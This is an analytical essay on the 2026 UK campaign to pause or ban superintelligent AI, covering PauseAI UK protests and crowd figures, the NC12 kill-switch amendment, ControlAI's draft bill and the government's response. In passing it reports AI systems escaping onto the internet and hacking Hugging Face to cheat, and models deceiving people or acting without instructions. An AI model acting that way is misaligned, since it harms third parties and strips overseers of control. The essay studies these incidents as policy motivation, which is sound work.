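In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI was advancing so fast that it could wipe out humanity in the near future. His former colleague Evan Hubinger said he personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. News of AI agents hacking companies had already made people uneasy. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, but he does not give a source for the number or say what signing up involved. Miller told him that the group had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

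Volunteers organised an emergency protest at the gates of Downing Street. Foot dates it to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the day after. Miller said his demand was easier to meet than those of climate campaigners, because nobody would have to stop using energy and companies would only have to refrain from building the next generation of AI. That is true for most of the public, but the companies and countries leading AI development would give up a great deal. On 15 September Louise Haigh, deputy to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology. She said the government was ready to work with international partners but did not offer a pause. ControlAI's draft bill reached Parliament the same month.

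Press coverage was mostly sympathetic. Foot, in a local London paper, let Miller answer the suspicion that talk of extinction is a marketing stunt. Foot also shortened the timescale of Hubinger's warning, reporting a 10 per cent chance "by the end of the decade" when Hubinger had meant the next ten years. IBTimes UK reported that experts disagreed about how likely the danger was and how soon it might come. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* opens with Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who helped organise the emergency protest. She has put her astrophysics degree on hold, thinks AI could cause extinction within two years, and cries about it a few times a week.

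The profile is affectionate, but it doesn't portray PauseAI UK as the group hopes to be seen. Miller wants a measured tone and positive images that appeal to people who have never been to a protest, but Huck's photographs show demonstrators with a "Wheel of P(doom)" that has a segment reading "Everyone Dies". P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The group's next march, on 21 November, went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The marchers, most of them young, demanded an international treaty to halt the training of the most advanced models. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both put the crowd at about 1,000. Mills adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally. Neither report names anyone who counted the crowd,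 and the figure may well be the organisers' own.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a separate march over the same route. Mills reports that hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and that the police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. The marchers called for state controls on AI and data centre growth. Pull the Plug had invited supporters to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Inviting these groups is a natural way to build a broad movement on the left, but PauseAI UK would find it hard to copy because it tries to stay strictly non-partisan.

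### Do the crowds double every seven months?

Miller's review includes the claim that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months since the group began. These are the main counts.

| Date | Place | Crowd | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2 | Miller |
| February 2025 | Parliament Square | About 20 | Valentine Jones |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | About 75, or "a few dozen" | A commenter on Miller's review; Transformer |
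| February 2026 | King's Cross | About 300 at peak, or 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | About 1,000 | Ciudad CCS; Mills |

Growth from 300 to 1,000 in just under nine months is a doubling every five months, faster than Miller claimed. But the doubling time depends on which February figure is used. It is almost nine months with Pull the Plug's figure of 500, and about three months if only the 150 or so marchers who came with PauseAI are counted. These figures are too few and too rounded to establish whether growth was faster than Miller claimed.

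Turnout at the earlier protests did not grow steadily either. According to the commenter who supplied the June figure, it was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, then fell in February 2025. The June protest also came around the time of a PauseAI conference in London that drew about 60 international volunteers, so visitors may have made up much of the crowd. Miller accepted most of the criticism and said he had not meant the seven months as a precise number. He said turnout was poor in February 2025 because he had been too busy to organise the protest properly, and that attendance always depends on how much work goes in.

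That is a significant concession, because his strategy assumes that progress in AI will bring people in. The two biggest jumps in turnout also have other explanations. Pull the Plug supplied half the marchers in February 2026, and the November march followed the alarm over Coxon. If tens of thousands of people did sign up in September, at most about one in twenty of them marched two months later.

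Miller's most hopeful scenario is that a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister then agrees to open talks on a global pause. If crowds doubled every seven months, a crowd of 1,000 would take until 2032 to reach a million. He expects a serious but survivable AI disaster to speed things up. The commenter multiplied a 50 per cent chance that the growth continues, a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster and a 10 per cent chance that the government then acts, which gave about 0.5 per cent. Miller replied that the chance of a disaster was closer to 30 per cent, and that a government would be much readier to act after one. He is right that the last two chances are linked. But with a 30 per cent chance of a disaster and a 50 per cent chance that the government responds, the total would still be only 7.5 per cent, and Britain would then have to persuade the United States and China.

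## The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the government's answer

Before its proposed ban on superintelligence reached Parliament, ControlAI worked on a narrower measure that the press called a kill switch. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as a change to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or just the AI systems running in them.

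The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the problem, and that the result was a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. Parliament would have received a report within seven days. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Eleven MPs added their names: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

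The measure uses the term "superintelligence" once, in a list of topics for a six-monthly report to Parliament, and no power depends on it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* therefore overstates the measure's effect in saying that it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside dozens of other proposals, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's page of the same title (2026) records that they voted on three of the other proposals, rejected all three and passed the bill. MPs did not vote on NC12 or on an amendment to send AISI technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours. That amendment resembles the reporting channel that PauseAI UK had proposed.

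Sobel then urged the House of Lords to take up the kill switch. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article for The House, he cited OpenAI's admission that AI systems it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat. By 21 August Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had tabled a very similar clause, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their clause also covered companies that deploy AI on a large scale. Kidron separately proposed that some AI products should need AISI's approval before anyone could offer them in Britain. To be approved, a product would have to be incapable of actions such as evading shutdown or copying itself dangerously.

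Supporters called the kill switch a "vital safety net", as Fadilpašić reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026). Another trade press article, Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026), covered the complaint that the switch would solve only half the problem while British firms relied so heavily on foreign technology.

The government had rejected the idea by 11 September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. That is true of a model that British users reach through American servers, but it is a weaker answer to an attack launched from a British data centre, one of the cases Andrea Miotti had in mind when he defended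 the amendment in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A better objection is that a data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, so closing it could disrupt the services that the minister wanted to protect.

### What the draft bill would forbid

ControlAI wrote its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

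This definition avoids a weakness of "A Narrow Path", which depended on measuring intelligence, but it has others. A system that could evade the police and cripple the power grid might qualify even if it were worse than people at most other tasks. A prosecutor would also have to prove, without a live test, that a system could defeat the army. Most of the draft's practical rules therefore concern three kinds of precursor, each easier to observe than superintelligence.

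| Precursor | What the draft covers | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record who uses it and report their capacity | Civil penalty |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people into harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human control | Developers must take official precautions against material improvements | A fine, or the penalties for developing superintelligence if the improvement was deliberate or reckless |
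| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue it intentionally | The same as for developing superintelligence |

The draft omits the licences and the cap on computing power that ControlAI had proposed earlier. The Home Secretary would have to make regulations naming each precursor before the rules on it could take effect. The draft makes these regulations compulsory but sets no deadline, so a reluctant minister could delay them.

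Enforcement would be much tougher than AISI's voluntary testing. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction if a model's precursor skills were approaching a level that threatened national security. A direction could stop a company's work for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. This power is meant for use before any harm occurs, whereas NC12 would have applied only after an AI system had contributed to a security breach or failure. The draft provides no appeal, so a company that objected would have to seek judicial review.

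The government would also have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The draft requires talks with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but leaves talks with China to the Home Secretary's judgment. The British ban would begin three months after the bill became law, whether or not the talks or treaty had been concluded. This is a bigger commitment than the international moratorium that peers debated in January.

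### A London company trains a better hacker

Suppose the draft bill is in force, the Home Secretary has made the regulations, and a London company with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion trains a model that is better at hacking than its predecessor.

The court would need to decide whether the model can break into systems independently. The definition excludes a tool that needs a skilled person to direct the important steps, but it covers a model that plans and carries out a break-in after a one-line request, because the draft disregards nominal human involvement. The improvement must also be material, which the draft explains elsewhere as an increase that an expert would consider meaningful.

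If the company set out to improve the model's hacking ability, perhaps to sell the model to firms that want to test their own defences, section 7(2) would apply. Under that section, work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. The company would commit the intentional offence even if it never wanted to build a superintelligence. It could not defend itself by pointing to the model's benefits or to a voluntary safety code.

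The company may instead have wanted to make its AI better at programming, and made it better at hacking as a by-product. Prosecutors would then have to prove recklessness, meaning that there was a substantial risk that the work could help to develop superintelligence, and that the company ignored this risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Section 8(2) presumes the substantial risk on the basis of the improvement itself, so the argument in court would be about how carefully the company had behaved. Its best defence would be that it had followed the official precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data. Breaking a relevant precaution would be enough to prove recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary.

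The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so this company could pay up to £200 million. If the offence continued, the court could add 5 per cent of average daily turnover, about £274,000, for each day.

Individuals could face life imprisonment. Anyone partly responsible for the company's offence would also be guilty of it, unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were involved in, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to consider seniority, so a junior engineer would be unlikely to receive the longest sentences. But an engineer who knew the project was meant to improve hacking would have no defence.

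### What laboratories already do

The example is close to normal practice at frontier AI companies. Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of security flaws and that the company shared the model with selected technology firms. Network defenders want this ability as much as attackers do. Under the draft, a British company could not deliberately train a model to break into systems autonomously, even for defenders. Government agencies would face the same ban, because these parts of the draft bind the Crown.

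The rules on automated research are less restrictive. They apply when an AI system shapes the aims, designs or methods of AI research and no person has approved these before each important stage. An engineer could still use a chatbot to write training code, the hard case for "A Narrow Path", as long as somebody had approved the plan. A group of AI agents that chose and ran its own experiments overnight would probably be illegal. The approval requirement is the weak point, because a company might comply by having someone sign off plans that they barely understood. The draft disregards nominal human involvement when it defines precursor skills, but has no such rule for approving research.

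Sobel's article in The House defends the ban on superintelligence but does not discuss how the draft would affect current models. The draft gives developers some protection. Precautions must be proportionate to the risk, the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they restrict no more than necessary, and a reporting scheme would shield companies that report their own accidents. These provisions would help a developer whose model unintentionally became better at hacking, but not one that wanted to improve its model's hacking ability for defence. An exemption for authorised security testing would be a sensible addition.

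A company could avoid the offences by moving its work abroad, because they cover only activities in Britain, including projects with a substantial part of their technical or organisational steps there. A London team that designed a model for training in a Texan data centre would probably still be liable. An American company that did all its work at home would not be, though a superintelligence it built could threaten Britain just as much. The draft would forbid anyone to deploy or operate a superintelligence in Britain, but if one had already been built, the ban would have failed in its main purpose.

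### The bill reaches the Commons

ControlAI published the bill's text on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule the next day. He told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command and able to seize critical infrastructure. He also used the Brexit campaign's slogan, saying "we need to take back control", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This appeal to sovereignty suits a domestic ban but does not address superintelligent AI in other countries' data centres. Sobel had acknowledged in The House that his bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but argued that it would at least force the government to confront the threat.

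Sobel's bill appears to follow ControlAI's draft closely. The definition Out-Law quotes from the bill differs from the draft's by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities", and the outline of offences, monitoring and treaty duty is the same. The bill may still differ elsewhere, and some changes would improve on the draft. For example, section 20 of the draft sets the fine for ignoring the official precautions but refers to the wrong part of section 13.

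Out-Law, a publication of the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentioned the bill's poor prospects. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (TIME, 2026) presented the bill as part of a wider movement, together with the American bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The defence think tank RUSI published a guest commentary that called prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. That claim is far too confident, because the law would bind only one country.

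On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, only about one in 20 members of the two Houses, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

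The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays MPs consider other private members' bills first, and once time runs out a single MP can block any remaining bill by calling out "object". It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill.

### A narrower government plan

The government had already refused to support the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, the government said that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring targeted measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This was a small change from its earlier position. Before Burnham took office, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given MPs much the same answer as Lloyd gave the Lords, according to Westminster Brief.

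Later in September Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI after Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report was right, Anthropic's decision showed the limits of voluntary testing better than anything in Sobel's speech. It was also a reason to make testing compulsory, a remedy well short of a ban.

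The government moved in roughly that direction in October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, on the 19th it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it understand how AI causes security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), which seems to cover the same change, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

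If Smith is right about the reach of the government's clause, it would cover foreign laboratories that Sobel's offences would miss. That fits ministers' complaint that a kill switch would do nothing about models abroad. But a British inspector would have trouble getting into a Californian office without the company's cooperation. ControlAI had asked for inspection powers to enforce a ban, but the government proposed inspections without banning any kind of AI.

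### Two committees

Two parliamentary committees also examined advanced AI in 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence. It introduced him by quoting Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself and supersede people, and asked what that would mean for the human race. The committee also questioned Narayan. Its members clearly took the fear behind Sobel's bill seriously, but hearing evidence about human extinction does not amount to endorsing a ban.

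*Guardrails for Growth*, a report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for a regulator with the power to halt models. ControlAI's draft gives a similar power to the Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement to a public authority. More importantly, a regulator could let a developer carry on with a model that passes its tests, while the draft would still make it a crime to deliberately improve that model's hacking ability or to hand its further development to other AIs.

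There is no evidence that ControlAI's briefings shaped either committee's conclusions. The AI companies and AISI had been publishing examples of models that deceived people or acted without instructions, which gave MPs and peers ample reason to investigate.
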